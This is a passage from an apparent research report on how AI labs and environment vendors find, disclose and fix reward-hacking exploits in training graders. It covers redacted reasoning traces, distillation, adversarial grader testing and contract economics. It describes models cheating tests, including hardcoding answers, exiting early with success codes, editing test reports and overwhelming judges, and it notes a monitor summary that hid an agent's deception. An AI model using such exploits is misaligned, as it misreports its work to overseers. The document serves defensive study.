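The vendor can now repair the task by stopping the clock or naming the month in the instruction. If the lab had cut the run down to its essential commands, as it would for an exploit report, a replay would have finished before midnight and the reversed payments would have looked like a random mistake. The vendor therefore needs the timing, but only as minutes since the start.

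A competitor who read the original reasoning would have learned that the model had trained on a series of accounting tasks and that it thinks about how graders work, but the vendor doesn't need either fact to fix the clock.

### Four methods compared

The easiest method is to delete the reasoning and send the rest. A program can do most of this, but a person still has to check the actions, because reasoning also appears in code comments and closing summaries. In the public dataset that Auriel recommends for practice, some agents have a tool called `think`, which records reasoning as if it were an action. Checking ten trajectories for leftover reasoning might take an hour.

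Reviewers who can read a model's reasoning catch more reward hacking than those who see only its actions, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Deleting the reasoning can also hide the effect of a confusing instruction. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the visible answer didn't mention the hint. A vendor who can't see the reasoning could likewise miss the effect of a misleading sentence in its task. In the accounting example, the vendor could guess the cause because the model looked up the date just before it reversed the payments. If the model had noticed the date at the bottom of a page it was reading for another reason, the vendor might have concluded that the model was careless.

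A summary of the reasoning avoids much of this guesswork and may be easier to use than the original. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they diagnose errors in reasoning text, and several complained that the text was too long and had no summary. But summaries lose detail. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with versions that a model had rewritten passage by passage. It found close matches for 91% of the original text in the rewritten versions and for 18% in the summaries, and readers clearly found the rewritten versions more informative. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues on how much summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with how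 much of the prompt the reader could see, which is a reason to send the exact task prompt with every summary.

A summary that gives the wrong motive for an agent's actions is a greater danger. The Hugging Face investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, that model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and its summaries may have been too charitable. Readers in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation quoted an example in which an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The summary didn't make the deception clear, and the investigators called it "substantially misleading". A second analysis agent they asked to check suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

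An overly harsh summary would do as much damage in the accounting case. If the vendor read that the model had reversed the payments to hide a mistake, it might add fraud checks and leave the clock running. Even an accurate summary can pass on something false, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that raw reasoning can contain hallucinated content. A model may write that a file is missing when it never looked for it. The summary should separate what the model wrote in its reasoning from what the environment returned, and someone has to check it against the original. Reading ten trajectories at Auriel's speed, writing the summaries and having a colleague check them could easily take three hours.

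A lab can instead redact lightly and release only a few trajectories. This preserves more detail about each run, but the vendor may draw the wrong conclusions from the selection. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave them 1,196 from a broader search for agents that used a shared message board. With the additional data and time, the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. For example, they had thought that a word in many messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

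Choosing trajectories at random avoids this bias, but a sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including a fault that affects 2% of rollouts. For rare faults, the lab has to pick the trajectories, and it should tell the vendor how it picked them. METR calls its own review highly biased because it covered only failed runs. Reading failed runs can't reveal a grader that accepts wrong answers. Adding one or two successful runs of the same task would help, and would show the vendor what the model did differently when it succeeded.

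In re-enactment, the lab runs a publicly available model on the same task until it fails in the same way, then sends the vendor that model's trajectory, so no text from the secret model leaves the lab. An open-weight model, such as one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, suits this best because its reasoning is fully visible and the vendor can run it too. The lab should use the vendor's container and a plain system prompt, since the lab's usual prompt would put its secrets back into the trajectory.

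In the accounting case, the lab could set the clock to 23:58 and run the public model. If that model reverses its payments in 5% of rollouts, the lab needs about 60 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The lab saves most of the redaction time, but it pays for the rollouts, and someone has to find one that matches.

The public model may also fail for a different reason than the lab's model did. It might reverse the payments because it misread an invoice, and the vendor would then repair the wrong thing. The lab can test for this by fixing the suspected fault in its own copy of the environment and running both models again. If both failures disappear, they probably had the same cause. No published study appears to have measured how often re-enactment succeeds, but it may be difficult with the newest models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected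 more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. A weaker model with a plain prompt may therefore never attempt what the lab's model did.

### What outside reviewers have managed with partial access

No vendor has publicly described working from redacted trajectories, so the closest evidence comes from outside evaluators. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model and read its outputs will miss important problems. OpenAI has since given METR more access, with conditions.

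After METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato, who worked on the report, listed what the public version left out: some longer extracts of reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of these omissions affected the conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and considered the sample too small for confident conclusions. It had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning in June 2026. For the last two of these evaluations, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

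The Hugging Face investigation is the best-documented case of redacted reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Where they weren't sure what the model had meant, they added angle brackets. They stated at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

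Labs could copy these conventions almost unchanged. A vendor who can tell the model's words from the lab's, and can see where the lab was guessing, is less likely to base a fix on a doubtful reading of the model's motive. The lab could also list briefly what it removed and state whether any of it is relevant to the fault, which would take only minutes. But METR's readers can partly trust its paraphrases because the investigators had read the originals and don't work for OpenAI, whereas a vendor would have to rely on the lab's own account. Even with METR's involvement, some readers on LessWrong objected that the scope was too narrow and that OpenAI had too much control over an investigation it could call independent.

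METR wants more than redacted trajectories for future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, its list includes running the models involved, reproducing their behaviour in similar situations, and seeing complete transcripts or environments. Redacted trajectories may still be enough for a vendor. METR wants to know why a model misbehaves and whether it does so elsewhere, which is much harder than finding out that a clock should have stopped.

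### Could a competitor train on the trajectories?

Labs guard reasoning text mainly because competitors can train on it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which most training environments also exercise. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

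Deleting the reasoning gives less protection than a lab might hope, because another model can be trained to reconstruct a plausible version of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model that initially scored 71.2% on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 68.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, and only 19.8% when OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning were added. When they instead trained it on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the answers and summaries, it scored 76.0%. The gain was much larger on a harder science test, from 28.3% to 43.7%, but there was none on a coding test.

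Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, did find an effect in coding. Wang took 5,000 examples from a coding agent based on Anthropic's Fable 5 and replaced the original reasoning with text from a model trained to write in the student model's style. The student trained on the replacements scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another, while a student trained on the originals scored 64.6% and 52.4%. The replacements may not be better, because Wang ran each version only once, and the score of the student trained on the originals fell from 66% to 34% on the first test during training before recovering. But the replacements do seem to be about as good, so a lab that removes the reasoning but leaves complete actions and answers has not prevented imitation.

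Rewriting the reasoning can make it less useful for training. Ding and colleagues removed expressions such as "hmm" and "wait" and put each conclusion before the steps that led to it. A large student model trained on the result still learned from it, but scored 46.9% on a mathematics competition instead of 54.2%. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in student accuracy of up to 61.3%. Rewriting can also plant a watermark, a hidden association that shows up later in any model trained on the text. A lab could in principle trace a leak by giving each vendor a different watermark, but a handful of trajectories would probably be too few for a model to learn it. Rewriting is also a poor idea when an engineer has to diagnose a fault from the text, and a one-sentence summary gives a competitor even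 less information.

In a June 2026 blog post, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people overrate the importance of distillation. He says that data from other models mostly gives a new model a start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. That stage uses the model's own rollouts, so a competitor's trajectories are of no use in it. He points out that DeepSeek trained one of its early reasoning models without any such starting data, though less efficiently. He names the diversity of environments and their robustness against reward hacking among the real bottlenecks, which suggests that competitors gain more from a vendor's repaired environments than from a lab's trajectories. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so he has some interest in playing down the practice, but his account of how the training works is sound. Just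 Security, by contrast, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, and reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek had harvested its outputs. Anthropic's figures show that the labs that harvested the data considered it worth a lot of trouble, but not how much it improved their models.

A lab that sends excerpts instead of complete trajectories would also give away little training data. Auriel recommends comparing at least five trajectories from a failing type of task, and says that ten will show where the model gets stuck. Auriel's 185-message record contains about 90 turns by the agent, so ten complete trajectories of that length for each of 20 faults would contain about 18,000 turns. That is far fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but some 55 such trajectories would already match the size of Wang's training set, which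 had 5,000 single-turn examples. Sending only eight steps around each failure would reduce the total from 18,000 to 1,600. Those steps would also make poor training material, because they repeat the same few tasks, lack most of their context and mostly show the model getting something wrong.

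## What vendors can find by testing and training on their own

A vendor that receives neither exploit reports nor trajectories can still produce some of this evidence itself. It can pay a second expert to attempt its tasks, feed its graders wrong answers, use public models to attack the graders, read the results, and train an open-weight model on the tasks. The cheap checks catch most faults that would stop an honest attempt from succeeding. Looking for exploits is more expensive, and a search that finds none is weaker evidence that the tasks are sound.

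### A second expert and deliberately wrong answers

Blind attempts by a second expert catch most impossible tasks and over-strict tests, but they are expensive. In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Foody puts an expert's time at $150 an hour, so a task that takes ten hours of work costs $1,500. If solving it blind takes four hours, the second expert adds $600, or $120,000 for a batch of 200 tasks. A vendor that sells tasks for a few hundred dollars each can't afford that, but it could check 20 of the 200 for $12,000. If a tenth of the batch is faulty, the sample has nearly a 90% chance of including at least one faulty task, but the vendor would still have to find the others.

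A program can run a simpler check on every task. *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and runs a platform for training models, cleaned up open coding datasets. The company applied each task's reference fix and required the tests to pass, retrying failures up to ten times. It also ran the tests without any fix and required them to fail. It kept 4,522 of 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym but only 2,232 of 4,703 in Multi-SWE. The original containers in both datasets also held grading files that a model could read, and Prime Intellect now hides these until scoring.

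This check takes little more than computing time, but it can't reveal a test that rejects other correct solutions, because the reference fix passes its own tests by definition. The vendor still needs the second expert to find that fault.

Vendors can also test whether a grader rejects wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing graders before training, which means feeding them many faulty inputs to see what they accept. Its examples of weak graders include some that run only the tests a model can see and some that accept printed output as proof that the code works. A vendor could try the empty and constant answers that *Avalon-M1* recommends, along with each correct solution with one step removed and a correct answer to a slightly different question.

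*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests its grader on altered versions of a correct sequence of actions. Some changes should make the sequence fail and others shouldn't matter, and the tests check that the grader rejects only the first kind. An engineer might need a day to write such tests for a group of tasks that share a grader. Running them costs almost nothing, but they cover only the mistakes the engineer thought of.

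### Attacks by public models

A public model can find other exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 331 hackable environments from popular open benchmarks, along with 3,632 trajectories in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 hacked them. The exploits were specific to individual tasks, so repairing the software that the tasks share couldn't close them all, and a vendor has to try to hack each task separately.

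The vendor should tell the model to attack the grader, because a model that is trying to do the task will seldom reveal the grader's weaknesses. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents problems whose tests were easy to cheat on. The agents hardcoded the test cases on 0 to 2.1% of the 145 clearly worded problems. On ambiguous problems the rates were 22 to 44%, but these are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably very few such problems. If a model hacks without being told to, the vendor should therefore check the instructions as well as the grader.

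Exploits that a public model finds are likely to matter for the lab's model too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that different frontier models use similar sequences of commands to cheat, and that more models tend to try cheating on harder problems. But the models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) investigates a more direct way for exploits to spread, in which coding agents that work together pass them to one another.

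Rajan's tests with two Claude models showed that a stronger attacker can find much that a weaker one misses. But stronger models don't always cheat more when they aren't told to cheat. *EvilGenie* reports that the more capable Anthropic reasoning models hacked less, though it can't rule out that the hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. A vendor needs to attack its environments with the strongest model it can get, and repeat the attack when a stronger one comes out.

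Vendors can also automate the repairs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates between attacking a grader and fixing it. It warns that publishing the exploits and the automated attacker could make benchmarks easier to attack, which is less of a problem for a vendor that keeps both private. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* also checks that honest solutions still pass after each repair, then tests the repaired grader against stronger agents that were not used in the loop. A vendor could do the same by using last year's model for the repairs and saving the newest one for the final test.

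To estimate what share of exploits the attacker misses, a vendor could plant some itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses planted exploits to measure how often models hack. Its tasks contain known weaknesses, such as a hidden solution file, so a program can record every use of them without anyone reading the trajectory. If the attacker found six of ten planted exploits, it would probably also miss around four in ten of the accidental exploits that are about as hard to find.

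### Reading the trajectories

Someone has to read the attacker's trajectories to find exploits that nobody planted. At Auriel's reading speed, 200 trajectories would take 30 hours, which would cost $4,500 at Foody's hourly rate. A judging model can do the first pass. Lynch and Rosenfeld found that such a judge was highly effective in clear cases and that extra hidden tests added very little.

Bercovich and colleagues found that such a judge is worse at telling hacks from honest runs when it can't see the attacker's reasoning. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Companies that sell access to closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, so a vendor may want to run some of the attacks with an open-weight model, even if it is weaker.

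Vendors can also find broken tools by reading a model's ordinary attempts at tasks. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports three faults that the vendor found this way before training a model on its own tasks: its presentation tool returned an empty value even when a call had succeeded, its PDF reader garbled tables with several columns, and some Python packages were missing. After Mercor fixed these faults and made other changes, the average score of an untrained Qwen model rose from 22.74% to 28.69%. Not all of the gain came from the repairs, because Mercor also began warning the model when it was running out of space for text.

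Mercor recommends running the whole training set with as many simultaneous rollouts as training will use, which for Mercor meant 300 to 600. This is a vendor's best chance to catch timeouts and stale records before delivery. Mercor had to do a good deal of work to fix its own tools, which suggests that smaller vendors' tools have similar faults that the vendors haven't looked for.

### Why rare exploits stay hidden

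Suppose 100 tasks share a faulty grader, and a model tries to exploit it once in 5,000 rollouts on average. A vendor that runs each task twice has 200 rollouts and about a 4% chance (1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰) of seeing the exploit at least once. A lab that runs each task 64 times has 6,400 rollouts and about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9998⁶⁴⁰⁰).

| Rollouts | Tried once in 500 | Once in 5,000 | Once in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
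| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 6,400 | Almost 100% | 72% | 12% |
| 15,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

The vendor would need about 15,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding the exploit. At an assumed $1 per rollout, that would cost $15,000, which might be worth paying to test grading code that the vendor uses everywhere. But more rollouts won't help if the vendor's model isn't capable of the exploit or never attempts it.

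The table also understates the lab's advantage because it treats the frequency of exploits as fixed. This holds in testing, where the model doesn't change between rollouts, but in training each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely.

The effect is strongest on tasks that the model can't otherwise do. Suppose one of 64 rollouts uses the exploit and the other 63 fail. The exploit's advantage is 1 − 1/64, or 0.98. GRPO normally divides this by the standard deviation of the 64 scores, 0.124, which gives 7.9. If 16 other rollouts had solved the task without the exploit, the exploit's result would have been only 1.7. A single exploit on a hard task can therefore change the model a good deal.

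### Training an open-weight model

A vendor that trains a model itself can use the same effect to find exploits. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how quickly training can amplify a rare behaviour. Its researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They trained a separate copy for each word, for 100 steps of 128 rollouts each.

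| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no behaviour is rare enough to be safe. The data support this only down to a rate of 0.16%, which is still eight times as common as the exploit in the calculation above. The behaviour tested was also using a word, which takes much less skill than tampering with a test. But a run costs only $0.64 and takes half an hour.

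In a related experiment, the researchers gave the model writing tasks with up to nine visible rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 38 training steps. With seven rules and partial credit, which the model could gradually learn to earn, this took 77 steps. This suggests that a vendor looking for exploits should include tasks that its model nearly always fails, although the model may also be too weak to find the exploits in those tasks.

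#### EleutherAI's experiments

Training on real coding exploits has proved harder. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to watch reward hacking develop. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a grader that accepted the exploit and a secure grader for comparison. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted code could alter the inputs the grader used to compute the expected answers. Every problem also contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

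The researchers worked mainly with Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried reinforcement learning with one attempt per problem, and with several attempts and feedback from the earlier ones, and they varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. In every variant, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

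The group then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A vendor that trained only a Qwen model could easily have concluded that its graders were sound, even though every problem in the set had a planted exploit.

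EleutherAI chose not to tell models to look for hacks during reinforcement learning because it wanted to imitate ordinary training. A vendor only wants to know whether the grader can be beaten, so it can tell the model to look for hacks.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and measured how often the model used them during training. At the first checkpoint, EleutherAI found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. By a late checkpoint, the rate was 61%. Four of the exploit types, generally the more complicated ones, didn't appear until well into training. The training was supervised, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

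The follow-up also shows that early exploits can be hard to spot in a model's reasoning. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have found them by accident. A vendor who searches its trajectories for suspicious words would miss most exploits like these 56, and would do better to compare the results of a weak grader and a strict one.

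#### Open models that do learn exploits

Other experiments have had more success with open models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B by reinforcement learning on hackable coding environments, then tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating. Earlier training meant to give the model good character didn't prevent the hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* gave open models three planted loopholes. The models could submit an object that compares as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report.

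The models in that second study had help, either from prompts or from earlier training on documents about the loopholes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses both kinds of help with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, over 500 steps of GRPO. It rewards them with a leaky grader and uses a strict grader only for auditing. Its result therefore contradicts EleutherAI's less than it seems to. Small models can learn exploits, but a vendor may have to pick the right model family and tell the model what to look for, which makes exploits nobody has imagined the hardest to find.

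Builders have still found faults they had not anticipated by training. When the *Gaia2* team used its grader as a reward, the agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the judging model on search tasks and got undeserved passes. A general check on output style fixed this. Prime Intellect reports seeing hacks in its own runs, and lists editable test files and leaked answers among the weaknesses that a trained model eventually finds.

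Training can also expose a grader that rejects good work. Mercor trained a model repeatedly on 32 tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. Each pass used eight rollouts per task, or only 256 in total. The model learned much more slowly on tasks where the grader compared files before and after the attempt than on tasks where the grader read only the final answer. Mercor traced this to the way the grader extracted the files, replaced the comparison tool, and found that the model could then learn those tasks.

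In a larger run, Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air, a mid-sized open-weight model, on coding tasks for two days on six computers, which normally hold eight graphics chips each. That comes to about 2,300 chip-hours, or roughly $7,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Foody says a run on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks used about $500,000 of computing. A vendor with a contract worth $300,000 a quarter could pay for the first run but not the second.

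Vendors also have to check the terms of use for closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Running a closed model against a grader looks like ordinary testing, but training another model on the resulting trajectories could break the terms. Training an open-weight model with reinforcement learning on its own rollouts mostly avoids the problem, unless a closed model supplies the scores. The terms vary between companies and change over time, so a vendor should get its customer's written permission before training on anything the customer's model produced.

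### When a higher score proves little

seanzcai advises vendors to train models on their own tasks before delivery, to test the quality of their data and to convince buyers that training on it can improve a model. He expects labs to most trust specialised vendors whose engineers can do this.

Mercor has published several such results, all of which are its own claims. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that Applied Compute, a Mercor partner, trained an open-weight model on 874 tasks in law, banking and consulting. The model's first-attempt success rate nearly doubled from 3.8% on a benchmark that Mercor also wrote. A successor trained on about 2,000 tasks took first place on the corporate law part of that benchmark, according to Mercor (2026). The September guide reports gains for a larger model too.

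These results suggest that a model can learn something from the tasks, but they don't show that the graders are sound. A model that learns to exploit Mercor's style of grading may score higher on a benchmark graded the same way. Some of the gain may also have had little to do with professional skill. Mercor itself notes that many of the untrained model's failures were short replies saying it couldn't find the right files, which inflated the gain.

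The January run used every task unchanged. By September, after two more rounds of training, scores had risen, but Mercor was still finding ways to improve the benchmark's data and planned a corrected version. Training would likely raise scores even if some tasks were faulty, as long as most were good, so a vendor can't tell from a rising score which tasks to repair.

Mercor has better evidence that the learning was real. The improvement largely carried over when the model worked in different agent software, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Mercor didn't write. Mercor (2026) had earlier reported gains in medicine after training on law, consulting and banking, with a slight fall in finance that was within the margin of error. A trick that fools Mercor's graders would hardly help with Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, but it could still account for some of the gain on Mercor's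 own benchmark.

A vendor can separate real successes from undeserved passes by having experts regrade some of the passing work. In a hypothetical example, the pass rate rises from 20% to 40% during training, and experts accept 90% of the passes from before training but only 60% of those from after it. Real successes have then risen from 18% to 24% of rollouts, and undeserved passes from 2% to 16%. A sales chart would show that the pass rate had doubled, but the engineers would do better to start with the tasks that account for the undeserved passes.

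### Open collections

Vendors can also let outsiders look for faults. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a public registry where anyone can publish an environment for others to download, test and train on. In February, Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) counted more than 1,000 environments by over 250 creators, with more than 100,000 downloads. Users with different models will try things the builder never did, and unlike a lab, they can publish the whole trajectory.

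A public environment may not have been checked by anyone. In October 2025, when the Hub had over 400 environments, reviewers had looked at about 80 implementations, according to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). The company was offering $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to over $5,000 for complex ones, paid on successful completion. AI Engineer's *RL Environments at Scale* (2025), an account of a talk by Will Brown of Prime Intellect, also describes manual review of only a subset. Prime Intellect directs users to its Discord chat for feedback, where a report about one grader could easily get lost. In its cleaned-up datasets, it keeps a list of every task it dropped, so the original builders can start looking for problems there.

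An exclusive contract will usually prevent a vendor from publishing the tasks it sold. The vendor may still be able to publish the parts that many environments share, such as a simulated mail server or a file-comparison tool, if the contract leaves it the rights to them. Hugging Face already lists two environment vendors, Mercor and Fleet AI, on the committee that runs OpenEnv, a shared framework for environments. OpenEnv's maintainers coordinate through a public issue tracker, so every vendor using the code can see a fault reported there, and no lab has to admit that its model found it.

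## Deciding how much to disclose, and under what contract

Even a careful vendor will miss some exploits that appear only when a lab trains its newest model, so the lab has to decide how much to tell the vendor about them. For each option, it can estimate how much money the vendor's repairs would save, then subtract the cost of preparing the feedback and the expected loss from a leak:

net gain = (share of faults repaired × cost of the faults) − preparation cost − (leak probability × loss from a leak)

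The lab should disclose at the level where the net gain is largest.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab finds 50 faulty tasks in a batch of 500 and plans to buy four more batches from the same vendor. If the lab doesn't tell the vendor, each new batch will contain 50 tasks with the same faults. A task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in compute to train on, so the 200 faulty tasks would waste 200 × $3,400 = $680,000. The $2,400 is Mechanize's estimate, which Barber and Denain cite. The other figures are invented.

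| What the lab sends | Share repaired | Preparation cost | Leak probability | Net gain if a leak costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels saying which tasks are faulty | 30% | $5,000 | 0.1% | $194,000 |
| Exploit reports | 70% | $40,000 | 1% | $386,000 |
| Redacted trajectories | 85% | $60,000 | 3% | $368,000 |
| Full trajectories | 90% | $10,000 | 10% | $102,000 |

Exploit reports save 70% of $680,000, or $476,000. Subtracting $40,000 for preparation and $50,000 for the expected loss from leaks (1% of $5 million) leaves $386,000. Redacted trajectories would save another $102,000, but they cost $20,000 more to prepare and add $100,000 to the expected loss, so the lab would end up $18,000 worse off than with exploit reports.

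How much to disclose depends heavily on how much a leak would cost. Full trajectories are best if a leak would cost less than $1.2 million, redacted trajectories from there to $4.1 million, exploit reports from there to about $26 million, and labels from there to $199 million. Above that, even labels aren't worth sending.

The number of faulty tasks that the lab still expects to buy matters almost as much.

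| Change to the example (a leak still costs $5 million) | Best level | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab will buy only one more batch | Labels | $41,000 |
| The vendor would repair half the faults without help | Exploit reports | $148,000 |
| Tasks cost $4,500 each | Redacted trajectories | $963,000 |

With the original leak figures, exploit reports are better than labels once the lab expects about 59 more faulty tasks. A lab trying out a vendor could therefore start with labels and send reports if it decides to keep buying.

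The example uses the same loss for every level of disclosure, although a leaked trajectory would usually do more harm than a leaked exploit report. If a leaked report did a tenth as much harm, the net gain from reports would rise to $431,000. Reports would then be a better choice than redacted trajectories whenever a leaked trajectory cost more than $2.8 million.

The lab can also disclose more about some of the 50 tasks than others. A label may be enough for a test that requires an unmentioned function name, while the simulated clock that passes midnight may need a trajectory. The lab could label the whole batch first and write reports only for the faults that the vendor then fails to find.

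### What nobody has measured

No lab or vendor has published figures for the share of faults repaired after each kind of feedback, the time it takes to prepare that feedback, the probability of a leak or the loss a leak would cause. A lab could measure the preparation time in a week by having its engineers record their hours, and could estimate the share repaired by counting how many faults come back in later batches. Leaks are too rare for a single lab to estimate their probability from its own experience, though the Mercor breach shows that they can happen.

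The loss from a leak is the hardest input to estimate, but the price of exclusivity gives a rough lower bound. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a batch of 500 tasks costs $125,000 without exclusivity and $500,000 with it, a lab that pays the higher price presumably thinks keeping the tasks from its competitors is worth at least $375,000. The true figure could be much higher, and a trajectory reveals things about the model that the tasks don't. But a lab that sends only labels because it fears a loss above $26 million ought to be able to explain how a leak would cost that much.

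The cost of the faults is also uncertain. A lab that notices an exploit on the first day of training wastes less than $2,400 on the task. But the calculation leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of retraining a model that has learned to cheat. These could easily exceed the computing bill, in which case the example understates the value of feedback.

### How contract terms change the calculation

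Labs and vendors keep their contracts private, so it is hard to know how common most of the following terms are. The terms probably depend on who negotiates. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers often make their own contracts with data startups, while at firms such as OpenAI a central data team manages these relationships. A researcher spending a few hundred thousand dollars may sign the vendor's standard agreement, but a central team can write the lab's own terms once and use them with every vendor.

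A lab shouldn't buy exclusivity just to speak freely with the vendor. If exclusivity raised the price of a task from $1,000 to $4,500, four batches of 500 tasks would cost an extra $7 million, about ten times what the faults in the example cost. A lab that has bought exclusivity for other reasons should give more detailed feedback, because each faulty task now wastes $6,900. But exclusive terms sometimes end after a year, and the vendor may then sell the repaired environment to anyone, so the contract should keep the lab's feedback confidential for longer than the exclusivity lasts.

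A vendor can also assign separate teams to separate customers, as Mercor says it does for its most important ones. This makes a leak less likely, since the engineers who read one lab's reports don't build another lab's tasks. Most environment startups are too small to staff two teams. They could instead have one engineer read the reports and tell colleagues only what to change in the code.

Limits on reusing lessons are harder to enforce, because engineers can't unlearn what they learned from a report. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and that it is hard to define in law where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. A delay is more realistic than a ban on reuse. The vendor could repair the reporting lab's copy immediately and other labs' copies three months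 later.

The contract should also settle who owns a repair. If the lab owns it, the vendor may have to maintain two versions of the grading code, a repaired one for the lab and a faulty one for its other customers, and could ship the wrong one by mistake. If the vendor owns it, the lab needs a permanent right to use and change the repaired code. One workable split is for the vendor to own all repairs to shared code and the lab to own everything specific to its own tasks, including the text of the exploit report.

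Deletion dates limit how much a thief could take at once. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a vendor leaks whatever it holds. A trajectory the vendor keeps for three years has an 8.7% chance of leaking, while one it deletes after 90 days has about a 0.7% chance. The vendor should be allowed to keep the tests it wrote from the trajectory, because without them it may reintroduce the fault without noticing. The vendor also has to delete copies in backups and on employees' laptops, which a lab can't easily verify.

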